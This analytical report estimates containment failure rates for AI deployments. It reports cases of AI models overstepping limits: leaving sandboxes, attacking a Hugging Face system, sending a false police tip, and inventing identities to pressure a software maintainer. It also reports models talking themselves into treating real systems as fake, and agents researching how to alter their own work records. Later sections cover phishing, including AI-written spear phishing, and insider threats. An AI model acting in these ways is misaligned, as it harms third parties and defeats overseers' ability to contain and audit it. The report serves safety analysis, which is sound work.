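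This was one of the unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October. Others involved federal, state and local government websites, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). In response, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

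The police tip also shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a failure. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit filling in forms. The model may have stayed within its written limits, yet nobody at Anthropic wanted it to send false evidence to the police. AISI likewise never told its agents how they could and could not use the internet. If we count only breaches of written rules, operators with vague rules will appear to have the fewest failures.

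### Three things that have to go wrong

It is easier to carry these findings over to other operators if we divide the failure rate into parts. For an incident to run its course, a barrier must be open, the model must cross it, and nobody must stop the model in time:

rate = P(barrier open) × P(model crosses, if open) × P(nobody stops it, if crossed)

The first two factors give the rate of containment failures, and the third gives the share that continue unchecked. An operator that knows its own barriers and monitoring can use its own values for the first and third factors and take the second from tests of the model it uses.

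#### How often the barrier is open

This factor was 1 by choice at AISI, and close to 1 among Anthropic's 141,006 runs because Anthropic had selected runs with possible internet access. Neither figure helps estimate how often operators leave a barrier open by accident. In the search of 481 million transcripts, 1.9% showed signs of internet access, but that includes runs where access was intended and transcripts that only mention a web address.

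Some evidence suggests that containment barriers are left open more often than serious failures occur. When Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations in August, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. None had led to systems outside the sandbox being compromised.

OpenAI's environment was closed as far as anyone knew, until a model found a flaw in it. Whether a barrier counts as open therefore depends partly on the model's skill.

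#### How often the model crosses it

Mythos 5 crossed its limits in 21% of its AISI runs, about 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's 141,006 runs. The most likely reason is that few of Anthropic's models found the open path to the internet, since their prompts said there was none and many could presumably finish their exercise without it, whereas AISI's agents knew from the start that they could use the internet.

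Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to measure the tendency directly. In one simulation, a model was given a misconfigured hacking exercise that it could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic calculated the share of runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In another simulation, models worked on ordinary software, data and infrastructure tasks that they could not complete without testing or breaching the boundary of a sandbox.

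| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models in the table, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did far better than Mythos 5, but in the hacking exercise they caused severe harm more often than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The results also depended heavily on the scenario. Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully in a third of the hacking runs but never tried to leave the sandbox. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the production models attacked, while a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs.

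Anthropic warns that the absolute rates are probably too high, because the AI system that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task, come up in real use. Whenever a model did severe harm in the hacking exercise, it had expressed the correct belief that the situation was fake in some way. This may excuse some of the newer models' behaviour, but it offers little reassurance, because models can reach the same conclusion about real systems, as Mythos 5 did in July's published incident.

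Anthropic suspects that the newer models improved because of better training environments. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree over whether the later improvement comes from training or from awareness of being evaluated. If awareness is the reason, the crossing rate could be higher in real deployments than in tests.

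At face value, replacing Mythos 5 with one of the newer models would cut this factor by about 60%. An operator could achieve the same reduction by closing six of every ten open barriers. A fleet needs both improvements because it contains many barriers that nobody is checking.

#### How often nobody stops it

Nobody intervened to stop any of Anthropic's seven runs while they were in progress. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since tested several monitors on the transcripts, with mixed results.

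AISI did better because its general security monitoring noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The software maintainer's refusal also limited the damage, as did the caution of a member of the public who opened suspicious code only in an isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and wound down only after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish.

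#### Why average values can mislead

Multiplying the fleet-wide averages of each factor would be a mistake, because an operator that leaves barriers open is probably also bad at noticing when a model crosses them. Suppose 90% of operators have an open barrier in 1% of runs and miss 10% of crossings, while the other 10% have one open in 20% of runs and miss 90%. The averages are 2.9% and 18%, and their product is 0.52%. Multiplying the factors for each operator and then averaging gives 1.89%, more than three times as much. If every operator uses the same model, the chance that it crosses an open barrier scales both results equally.

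### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic believed the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave well. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

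Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was fake, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026.

The September assessment withdrew much of the July explanation. Anthropic now blames two flaws in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it pursues its task even when that could do harm. Anthropic also regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

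In experiments, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

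Opus 4.7, by contrast, had identified its target as a real company and treated the attack as allowed. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. This suggests that clearly stating the scope in the prompt would have helped with Opus 4.7, though Mythos 5 might have found a reason to ignore it.

The experiments also undermined July's most encouraging result. Anthropic restarted the internal research model from the moment it had backed away from its real target, and it backed away again in only about 5.5% of attempts, so its good behaviour had probably been luck. The original count could not show this because it included only one run per incident.

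The two explanations are compatible, since each incident required both an open barrier and a model that crossed it. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, so fixing the environment might be enough for a single laboratory. But across thousands of operators some barriers will always be open, and the September findings suggest that operators can't rely on a model's own restraint to make up for that.

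### Failures that nobody noticed

Every count so far is a lower bound, because it includes only failures that somebody found. The two victims Anthropic had reached by July had noticed nothing. The fourth incident went undiscovered for about seven months, even though Anthropic had the transcript and had just searched for that kind of event. Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

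The timing also suggests that one organisation's search can reveal failures at another. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident involving OpenAI's models. If Anthropic had not searched, OpenAI might have learned of the incident much later or never.

Anthropic's wide search found all four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring, but four incidents are too few to test the search well. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The test was also easy, because Anthropic already knew about those incidents when it ran the search. And because the search was for cases at least as severe as the four, its result doesn't rule out many milder ones, such as those disclosed in October.

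Even a complete search depends on accurate transcripts. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence in its incidents. At OpenAI, agents researched ways to alter the records of their own work, and Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and their data was missing a small part of the relevant activity.

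Outside investigators could improve these counts if they have enough access. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident period. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a broader arrangement that gives METR's researchers access to internal systems, and notes that it raises questions about their independence. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's own August report, so it could not uncover an incident that Anthropic had missed.

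## How often people are deceived: evidence from phishing experiments

Some containment barriers open only when a person acts, such as when an engineer approves a command, gives an agent a new password, or pastes in a prompt that somebody else wrote. An Anthropic employee pasted in such a prompt in the exercise in which cloud credentials were sent to an outside address. Other people can try to persuade an engineer to open a barrier, and so could a model. At AISI, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project.

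Nobody seems to have measured how often deception works on the people who run AI deployments. The closest evidence comes from phishing, in which an attacker sends a message to trick someone into clicking a link, opening a file or giving up a password. In both cases, a person with legitimate access receives a plausible request and does something the attacker can't do alone. Employers also run many simulated phishing attacks on their own staff, and they know how many people were targeted, so they can calculate failure rates.

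### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of simulated attacks on 19,789 employees of a large US hospital system in 2023. Each employee received one message a month, drawn from a set of ten lures, and failed by clicking the link. The hospital system randomly assigned employees to five groups. Four groups saw training material whenever they failed. This was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and was either general or tailored to the message that had fooled them. The fifth group saw only an error page.

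Click rates depended heavily on the lure. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked one about a change to the vacation policy. Rates differed widely even between related subjects, with only 7.6% clicking a notice about enrolling for staff benefits.

In the first month, 9.7% of employees fell for a simulated phishing attack. By the eighth month, 56% had fallen for at least one. Hundreds of them had avoided the first seven attacks before falling for the last.

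### Whether the same people keep clicking

Ho and colleagues also found that 25.9% of employees failed at least twice, 9.8% at least three times and 3.5% at least four times. Adding these shares to the 56% who failed at least once, plus a little for those who failed five or more times, gives an average of about 0.96 failures per person. Over eight messages, that is a failure rate of 12% per message.

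If every employee had the same 12% chance of failing each month, 36% of them (0.88^8) would get through all eight months and 64% would fail at least once. The table compares these figures with the actual results.

| Failed at least | Observed | If everyone had the same rate | If rates differed between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 56% | 64% | 56% |
| Twice | 25.9% | 25% | 26% |
| Three times | 9.8% | 6% | 10% |
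| Four times | 3.5% | 1% | 3% |

If all employees had been equally likely to click, more of them would have failed at least once and far fewer would have failed four times. Differences between lures can't explain this gap, because by Hoeffding's theorem a mix of easy and hard lures should make the totals of equally susceptible people vary less. With the real click rates of the eight most widely sent lures, about 66% of such people would fail at least once, 25% at least twice, 5.5% at least three times and 0.7% at least four times, which is slightly further from the data than if all the lures were equally effective.

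The last column shows a model in which each person has a fixed failure rate and these rates follow a beta distribution, a common curve for probabilities that vary between people. With an average of 12% and a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, the model fits the data almost perfectly. In this model, the most susceptible tenth of employees fail about 30% of the time and account for a quarter of all clicks, while the others fail about 10% of the time.

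This tenth of the staff clicked at three times the rate of everyone else, but the figure would have to be nine times for them to account for most of the failures. Even if an employer could identify this group and remove all its access, three quarters of the clicks would remain. Risk is spread far more evenly among this hospital system's staff than in the earlier example, where 1% of operators carried 91% of it.

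The model also assumes that clicking one message doesn't change a person's chance of clicking the next, which may be wrong. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 19,341 university staff over 17 campaigns, with an average click rate of 12.5%. Employees who had clicked one message clicked the next 20% of the time, against 9% for those who hadn't. Hydari and colleagues tried to separate lasting differences between people from the effect of the click itself, including the training page that followed it. They estimate that the click raised the chance of clicking the next message by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points before correcting for other causes.

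They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects who the employees are. This holds at their lower estimate, where the earlier click itself explains only about 12% of the pattern, but not at their upper estimate, where it explains about 60%. The effect of the earlier click was also larger when the next message used similar tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, rising from 4.1 points when the two messages shared no tactics to 11.1 points when they shared all of them.

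Another experiment found a similar difference in how easily people are deceived. Bender, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing feedback*, sent two simulated attacks, two weeks apart, to about 11,000 employees of a US health company. Among employees who received no feedback between the two, 50% of those who fell for the first message also fell for the second, compared with 22% of those who had ignored the first.

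### What training changes

Training did little to reduce failures at UC San Diego Health. The average failure rate of the four trained groups was 1.7 percentage points lower than that of the untrained group, and on the vacation message the trained groups did no better. Employees who had recently taken the required annual security course were no less likely to fail than those who had taken it long before.

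One reason is that few people read the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later. Employees who finished the reading version showed no such improvement, which makes it less likely that the interactive group did better only because they were more careful people.

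In another large trial, training backfired. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) worked with a company that sent eight simulated attacks to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. The half assigned to see a training page after a failure clicked 3,593 times, and the other half clicked 3,087 times. A follow-up survey, which only 151 people completed, suggests that the page created a false sense of security, because 43% of the respondents who remembered it said it had made them feel safe.

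In the study by Bender and colleagues, immediate feedback lowered the later failure rate by about 2.5 points averaged over all staff, which is close to the result at UC San Diego Health. The reduction was ten points among people who had fallen for the first message, but they were only about 9% of the staff. Most of the others had ignored the message, and feedback lowered their failure rate by just two points.

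Warnings worked much better. Lain and colleagues found that a short label above a message, saying it looked suspicious, cut clicks by 64%. A longer label that gave reasons did about as well. An AI operator could similarly put a warning next to an approval request that looks unusual. The benefit in normal use would probably be smaller, though, because the company in this trial labeled only simulated attacks. Labels would normally also appear on harmless messages, and people would learn to ignore some of them.

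### Why measured click rates differ so much

In Lain and colleagues' trial, 32% of employees clicked at least once. Employees as a whole clicked 5.7% of the messages, less than half the rate at UC San Diego Health. The warnings explain most of the difference, since the third of employees who didn't see them clicked about 10% of their messages.

Rates are much lower in ordinary company tests. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which draws on data from almost a hundred contributors, finds that the median click rate in simulated attacks is 40% higher by phone or text message than by email. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), an announcement from a company that supplied some of the data, gives the medians as 2% for phone or text message and 1.4% for email. The phone figure is less certain because it comes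 from only 35 campaigns.

At the other extreme, *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) reports that between 42% and 78% of university students clicked, depending on the lure.

Much of this range probably comes from the choice of lure. Verizon's median for email is close to the result of the weakest lures at UC San Diego Health, so many companies may be sending messages that are easy to spot. The rate also depends on who counts as a recipient. Ho and colleagues excluded employees who never logged in to their email during the study, which raises the rate. Recipients in the student experiment opened 92% of the messages, whereas Hydari and colleagues report that university staff opened 35% in the campaigns that recorded opens.

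Which of these rates applies depends on the attack. A criminal who sends the same crude message to a million addresses will succeed about as often as the weakest lures did. An attacker who wants a particular operator's credentials can find out what its staff care about and tailor the message to them, so the upper end of the range is a better guide to that risk.

### Messages written by AI

Language models make it cheap to tailor a message to its recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment so far, started with only the email addresses of university members. Software searched the web for each address, one model summarised the results about the person, and another wrote an email based on the summary, at a cost of about $0.03 per message.

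Generic messages got 3.9% of recipients to click, compared with 10.0% for messages personalised by AI and 24.2% for messages personalised by people. A stronger attacker would probably do better than 10%, because the experiment used only open models on local machines and only the top five search results. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, one of the research institutes involved, reports that the participants knew about the study in advance and had all received security training.

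In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found that phishing messages from their AI tool had a click rate of 54%, the same as messages from human experts. Ordinary scam emails had a click rate of 12%. The tool automatically collected information about each target and produced an accurate profile in 88% of cases. With only 101 participants in four groups, each click rate could be wrong by about 20 percentage points. The experiment shows that AI can write very effective phishing messages, but it was too small to show whether experts are still better.

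| Experiment | People | Generic or scam message | AI-written | Written by people or with an expert method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2026 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |

In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4's messages did better than generic ones but much worse than those written by people using a method based on psychological tricks. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test on about 9,000 university employees, using messages that appeared to come from inside the university. Those written by AI were as effective as those written by communications professionals. Czybik and colleagues also cite an experiment on 36,699 people in organisations of different sizes, where AI-written messages achieved click rates above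 30%, particularly in smaller companies. If this pattern holds generally, small operators may be easier to deceive than large ones.

Some researchers ask people what they would do instead of recording what they did. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) showed people messages with increasing amounts of information about their workplace, then asked how they judged each one and how they would respond. Their answers help explain why a message is convincing, but they are not click rates, because people who know they are judging messages are likely to be more suspicious than people clearing their inbox.

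These experiments all tested single messages, but a model could also hold a long conversation. The oldest evidence about that comes from role-play. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played an AI locked in a box and tried to persuade another person, by text chat alone, to let it out. The other person, the gatekeeper, expected to refuse. Yudkowsky won the first two games, then one of three more played for higher stakes. He never published the transcripts. Three wins in five games are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%, and the gatekeepers were volunteers who knew that nothing real would escape. The games show only that a determined person can sometimes talk someone out of a firm intention.

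### From a click to an open barrier

Click rates overstate the danger, partly because they measure only what happens after an attack gets past the email filter. This is true even of new attacks, which might be harder for a filter to recognise. UC San Diego Health had to configure its email system to let its simulated attacks through. When staff got this setting wrong for some employees, the filter quarantined nearly all of the simulated attacks sent to them.

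*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) also points out that a click is often not enough to compromise a computer, because security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. The victim usually has to do something else, such as enter a password. In the campaigns that Hydari and colleagues studied, 12.5% of recipients clicked, but only 3% entered a password when the test asked for one. Lain and colleagues found that 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action, although that share is too high because they couldn't detect people who opened an attachment and went no further.

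Even a stolen password may not help the attacker. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the hospital trial's researchers recommend two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. Similarly, in an AI deployment, the sandbox, network limits and monitoring may still be in place after someone approves the wrong request.

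Engineers who run AI agents are probably harder to fool than hospital staff. Lain and colleagues doubt that their results apply to software companies. In their trial, employees who used a computer every day for a single specialised program, such as a sales system, clicked most. They reported 7.6% of the simulated attacks, compared with 22% for office workers who used computers for many tasks.

But expertise may help less with an AI agent than with email. A phishing email often has a strange sender or link that an engineer can spot. A harmful request from a hijacked agent arrives through the operator's own software, looks like dozens of earlier requests, and may come from a tool the engineer has learned to trust. The employee who pasted in the harmful prompt worked at Anthropic, which builds these agents. This case shows that specialists can be deceived, though a single case is weak evidence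 of how often it happens.

### When any one of several people can open the barrier

If several people have the same authority, an attacker needs to deceive only one of them. Suppose k staff members can open the barrier, and each receives one message and has a chance c of falling for it. As with the fleet, the chance that at least one falls for it is 1 − (1 − c)^k.

The table uses the median email rate from company tests and the two rates for personalised messages from Czybik and colleagues.

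| People who can open the barrier | c = 1.4% (typical company test) | c = 10% (AI-personalised) | c = 24.2% (personalised by hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 10% | 24% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 41% | 75% |
| 20 | 25% | 88% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 76% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Reducing the number of people with this authority helps far more than training them. At a 10% click rate, going from 20 people to five reduces the chance that at least one clicks from 88% to 41%. If training lowered the click rate by 1.7 points, as it did at UC San Diego Health, training all 20 would reduce that chance only to 82%.

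The formula assumes that people fail independently, but when everyone receives the same lure, each person's chance of failing depends on how effective that lure is. At UC San Diego Health, the chance that at least one of five people would fail would have been 9% if all five received the weakest lure and 84% if they received the strongest. An attacker who can test several lures and keep the best will soon get close to the higher figure.

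Attackers also benefit from trying repeatedly. In that trial, 44% of employees went all eight months without a failure, so the chance that five randomly chosen employees would all do so was only about 2% (0.44^5).

Writing to more people also makes discovery more likely. Employees in Lain and colleagues' trial reported about 9% of the simulated attacks. At that rate, an attacker who writes to 20 people has an 86% chance of being reported by at least one of them, and an 88% chance of deceiving at least one if the messages are AI-personalised. The outcome then depends on whether a report arrives in time to stop the attack. Around 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. That is fast enough to stop many human attackers, but an AI agent with open network access can send out a file in seconds.

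Requiring two approvals is a stronger defence if the operator names both people in advance. At a 10% click rate, the chance that both fall for a phishing message is 1% if they fail independently, though it will be somewhat higher in practice because the same lure may well fool both. But if any two of the 20 people can approve the request, the chance that at least two fall for the message is still 61%.

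These numbers allow a rough estimate of one operator's yearly failure rate. Suppose five people can open a barrier, each receives one convincing message a year with a 10% chance of success, and the operator's other defences stop 99% of the attacks that deceive someone. The operator then has about a 0.5% chance of a containment failure each year, 50 times the rate of 1 in 10,000 used in the fleet examples. To reach 1 in 10,000 with the same five people, the other defences would have to stop all but one in 5,000 of the attacks that deceive someone.

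## How often insiders break the rules

An insider is anyone whose work gives them legitimate access to an organisation's systems, including contractors and suppliers' staff. The insiders who fell for phishing messages were deceived, but others know they are breaking a rule. Some want to do harm or enrich themselves, some act for an outsider who has bribed or threatened them, and some only want to finish work that a safeguard is holding up.

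ATARC's *Insider Risk Best Practices* (2025) uses the common division of insider threats into intentional and unintentional, and counts negligence and accidents as unintentional. Workarounds don't fit either group well, because the employee breaks the rule on purpose but intends no harm.

In an AI deployment, a malicious engineer could give an agent the password to a customer database, remove its restrictions and turn off the logs. The engineer can also choose a place that nobody is monitoring. *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) notes that Edward Snowden's job at the US National Security Agency included watching for security weaknesses. He arranged to move to a site that had not yet installed software to monitor unusual activity.

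A recruited administrator might do something much smaller, such as adding one address to the list of those the agent may contact. This takes a minute and looks like ordinary maintenance.

A developer whose agent can't download a package might open the sandbox's network access, finish the job and forget to close it. The open access would look just like a technical misconfiguration. Bunn and Sagan report similar behaviour at nuclear sites in the United States and Russia, where guards turned off intrusion detectors and staff broke security rules for convenience. At Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, a new detection system set off ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that should have shown guards the cause had been broken for months. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters passed through three alarmed fences there, and for a long time nobody responded.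 Users of an agent that keeps asking for permission may likewise switch the prompts off.

### What the breach figures leave out

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* covers about 22,600 confirmed data breaches. Insiders played a part in 12% of them, down from 18% the year before, though these figures include honest mistakes. Verizon counts deliberate abuse of access separately, as "privilege misuse", and reports the percentage of cases with each motive. The table estimates the number of breaches for each motive, assuming that the percentages apply to every case of misuse.

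| Cause | Breaches | Share of all breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by staff | 1,750 | 7.7% |
| Privilege misuse, all motives | 766 | 3.4% |
| Misuse for convenience | About 460 | 2.0% |
| Misuse for money | About 250 | 1.1% |
| Misuse out of a grudge | About 30 | 0.1% |

Most misuse is a workaround. Verizon's typical example is an employee who emails company data to a personal account so they can work from home.

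None of these shares is a failure rate. Calculating a rate per employee would require the number of people who could have caused such a breach, including those at organisations that had none, and nobody knows that number. If it were 10 million, 766 breaches would mean about one for every 13,000 people, and if it were 100 million, about one for every 130,000.

The insiders' share of breaches can also change when insiders behave exactly as before. If there had been half as many other breaches, the same 766 cases would have made up 6.5% of the total. This makes the recent trend hard to interpret. Verizon reports that misuse fell from 8% of breaches in 2024 to 7% in 2025 and 3% in 2026, but in 2026 it also collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. Adding those outside attacks would have lowered the insiders' share on its own.

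### Unapproved AI at work

Verizon does report AI use as a rate, finding that 45% of employees used AI on their work devices at least once every 15 days, up from 15% a year earlier. The press release for the report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), mistakenly describes the 45% as use of unapproved AI. The report's figure includes approved use.

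A better estimate uses another finding, that 67% of users reached AI services through accounts that did not belong to their employer. If both figures describe similar workforces, about 30% of employees regularly use AI at work through such accounts. Some employers may allow this. In the average company, more than 15% of users had installed AI browser extensions without authorisation, which more clearly breaks the rules.

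An employee who pastes source code into a chatbot leaks data, but this isn't a containment failure because the model hasn't acted outside its limits. The risk is greater when the employee runs an agent through a personal account. The employee then becomes the operator, and the company's sandbox, logs and approval rules may not apply. The company's list of deployments won't include the agent, so a survey that relies on such lists will undercount deployments and probably miss some of the least secure ones.

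Verizon adds that a small group of people usually commits many of an organisation's policy violations, but it gives no figures for the group's size. If Verizon is right, rule-breaking may be more concentrated than phishing clicks were among hospital staff.

### Removals from nuclear weapons duty

One of the best records for a yearly rate per person comes from the US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people who handle nuclear weapons and removes those it later finds unfit. The programme still operates under a Department of Defense manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022), but the detailed figures are old. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) lists the programme's size and removals for every year from 1975 to 1990.

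In 1975 the programme removed 5,128 of 119,625 people, or 4.3%. In 1990 it removed 1,900 of 66,510, or 2.9%. Over all 16 years it made about 66,000 removals in 1.65 million person-years, or 4.0% a year. At that rate, a team of five would have almost a one in five chance of having at least one member removed each year.

These removals measure how often supervisors judged someone unfit, not how often someone caused harm. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of them, and other reasons included drinking, poor attitude and criminal convictions. Negligence or delinquency in performing duties, the category closest to breaking rules on the job, accounted for 8%, or about one person in 320 each year. Policy also affected the rate. Abrams attributes most of its decline in the 1980s to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" rules that the military introduced in 1981.

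The screening also missed people. Between January 1989 and January 1990, three men who had served at the Bangor submarine base or aboard its submarines were implicated in killings, and a fourth shot himself on guard duty. All four had passed the screening. One was known to drink heavily and carry an unregistered gun, but nobody had told his superiors.

The 1990 figure of 1,900 counts people removed from the nuclear forces over a whole year, but Abrams treats it as the minimum number of unstable people present at any one time. If each had been unfit for six months before removal, about 950 of them would have been present at once, plus an unknown number whom the programme never caught. An AI operator that counts dismissals for misconduct would face the same problem, because the count depends on how long offenders stay and how hard the operator looks for them.

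An outsider could blackmail some employees over what they have viewed at work. One of Verizon's contributors, which monitors almost 270,000 computers, found that about one employee in 500 had used a work computer to view highly compromising material, such as extremist content. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 20 administrators had done so would be about 4%. Most such people will never receive a threat, let alone give in to one.

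### How criminals recruited Coinbase's support staff

Paying insiders is a simpler way to recruit them. In May 2025 Coinbase (2025), the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, told regulators that an outsider had paid several support workers abroad to copy customer data. The workers needed access to this data for their jobs, so the criminals did not have to get past any technical barrier.

Some of the workers were employees of TaskUs, which ran customer support for Coinbase from Indore, India. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) reports that TaskUs workers there earned $500 to $700 a month. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a lawsuit alleging that the criminals paid $200 for each photo of a customer's account. One photo would have earned a worker about a third of a month's wages.

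The lawsuit alleges that one employee began stealing data in September 2024 and, with an accomplice, recruited colleagues. It also alleges that team leaders and operations managers took part. TaskUs denies this and says it found only two thieves. It laid off 226 people who worked on the Coinbase account. If those 226 were the whole team, TaskUs's count would mean just under 1% of it took bribes. But criminals had targeted this team, so the figure is weak evidence about support staff elsewhere.

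The criminals used the stolen data to pose as Coinbase employees and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. The data did not itself give them access to customers' accounts. The breach affected more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase estimated its cost at $180 million to $400 million. The company refused to pay a $20 million ransom. Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reports that Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India in December 2025.

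In the months before the ransom demand, Coinbase's monitoring had caught workers looking at data without a business reason, and the company had dismissed them. It concluded that these cases were part of one campaign only after the demand arrived. An AI operator that catches one bribed administrator could likewise treat the case as closed while the briber approaches others.

### The two-person rule

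A common defence against a corrupt or careless insider is to require two people to agree before anyone takes a dangerous step. An AI operator might require this before giving an agent new credentials or removing one of its restrictions.

Suppose the first person makes a harmful request once in every 1,000 requests, and the second wrongly approves a harmful request with the same probability. If the two are independent, a harmful change gets through once in a million requests (0.001 × 0.001). But the second number should be the chance that the second person fails *given that the first already has*:

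P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, if the first has failed)

If the second person has a 5% chance of going along, the combined chance is 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000, which makes the rule 50 times weaker than it appeared. In a fleet of 10,000 operators that each handle one such request a year, the chance of at least one harmful change rises from 1% to 39%.

| Chance that the second person goes along | Harmful changes that get through |
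|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Hiring more reliable people does not solve this if they still go along with each other. If only one in 10,000 of the first person's requests were harmful, but the second person still went along with 5% of those, a harmful change would get through once in 200,000 requests. That is five times the rate expected if the original staff had acted independently.

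A figure of 5% can arise without a conspiracy if the second person approves one request in 20 without reading it. Dumas (2001) lists habit, routine, boredom, isolation and stress among the causes of serious failures in nuclear forces, and argues that moving responsibility from individuals to groups does not by itself protect against human error or malice.

Deference has a similar effect, but mainly on requests from senior people. A junior engineer may assume that the head of infrastructure has a good reason for wanting the logs turned off. The approval then adds almost no protection when the requester can do the most damage.

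Collusion is a greater risk because the first insider can look for a willing partner. If 1% of colleagues would agree to help, and the first insider can sound out 19 of them without being reported, the chance of finding at least one is 17%. Bunn and Sagan note that nuclear security experts in one survey generally considered a lone insider a credible threat but did not consider a conspiracy credible. A Sandia National Laboratories study of major heists, however, found insider conspiracies more often than insiders acting alone. The study probably overstates how common conspiracies are overall, since a theft that one person could easily commit is less likely to become a major heist. Its finding is still relevant to operators whose most valuable systems already require two approvals.

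Operators can make the two people more independent. Naming both approvers in advance helps against phishing, but it also lets a briber know whom to pay. A safer method is for software to pick the second person at random from outside the first person's chain of command, after the request is submitted. To measure routine approval, an operator could submit fake harmful requests, much as companies send fake phishing emails. About 300 refusals in a row would show with 95% confidence that the approval rate for such requests is below 1%. This test would not detect collusion, because the conspirators would know which request was theirs.

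### Whether sabotage is too rare to matter

Verizon argues that an organisation's own people are much more likely to make a mistake or lose something than to abuse their access on purpose. In its figures, mistakes and misuse for convenience together caused about 2,200 breaches, while misuse for all other motives caused about 300. Grudges, the motive closest to sabotage, caused only about one breach in 700. An operator that wants fewer containment failures should therefore start with mistakes and workarounds.

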